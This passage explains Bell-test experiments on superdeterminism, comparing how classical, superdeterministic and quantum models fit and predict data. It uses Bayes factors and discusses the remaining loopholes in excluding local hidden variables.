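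One model let the left setting influence the right outcome. Another was superdeterministic, with a hidden variable that influenced both outcomes and the left setting. The third, a quantum model, linked the stations only through a shared pair of quantum systems. The two classical models fitted the first set of data better than the quantum model did, but predicted the second set worse, by about five standard deviations.

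The likely reason is overfitting. In any finite set of data, the outcomes at one station vary slightly with the distant setting by chance. The classical models could fit these fluctuations as if they were real effects, because they avoid signals between the stations only when their parameters are finely tuned. The quantum model cannot produce such signals. Daley and colleagues checked this explanation by destroying the entanglement and repeating the test. An ordinary local model could now explain the results, and it predicted about as well as the quantum model. The model with an influence between the stations again fitted better but predicted noticeably worse, and the superdeterministic model showed the same pattern marginally.

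Bayes' theorem penalises flexible models for the same reason. A model that could have fitted many results must divide its probability among them, which leaves less for the result that occurs. Jaynes emphasised that this is a quantitative form of Ockham's razor.

Daley and colleagues say their result overturns the claim that nobody can test superdeterminism, but it does so only for models whose parameters are free to take any value. They acknowledge that a model restricted to exactly the quantum predictions would do as well as the quantum model. The standard de Broglie–Bohm theory is probably an example. They knew of no superdeterministic theory of this kind, but the |a·λ| model comes close for the singlet state. It has no adjustable parameters, so it would predict new singlet data as well as quantum theory does.

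### A link that no data can exclude

No experiment of this kind can distinguish quantum theory from a local model that links λ and the settings so that each result has its exact quantum probability. The Bayes factor between the two is 1 however many trials anyone runs, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Hensen and colleagues accept that no Bell test can exclude every conceivable local theory, because nobody can prove when and where a random setting came into existence.

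Experiments can still narrow the possibilities. Hensen and colleagues excluded theories in which something fixes the settings up to 690 nanoseconds before the equipment records them, and experiments that use starlight to choose the settings push any common cause much further back. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out a less obvious loophole. The usual analyses allow the particles' behavior to depend on earlier trials but assume that the settings picked by the random number generators do not. Gill and colleagues report that the experimental groups disagree about this loophole, with some saying that they have closed it and others saying that nobody could.

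Del Santo and Gisin nevertheless conclude that the experiments exclude local hidden variables "beyond any reasonable doubt". The Bayes factors support this conclusion for theories with free settings. Rejecting a theory with an unrestricted link between the settings and the hidden variables requires some other reason, such as the fine-tuning the theory needs, which a Bayesian has to express in the prior.
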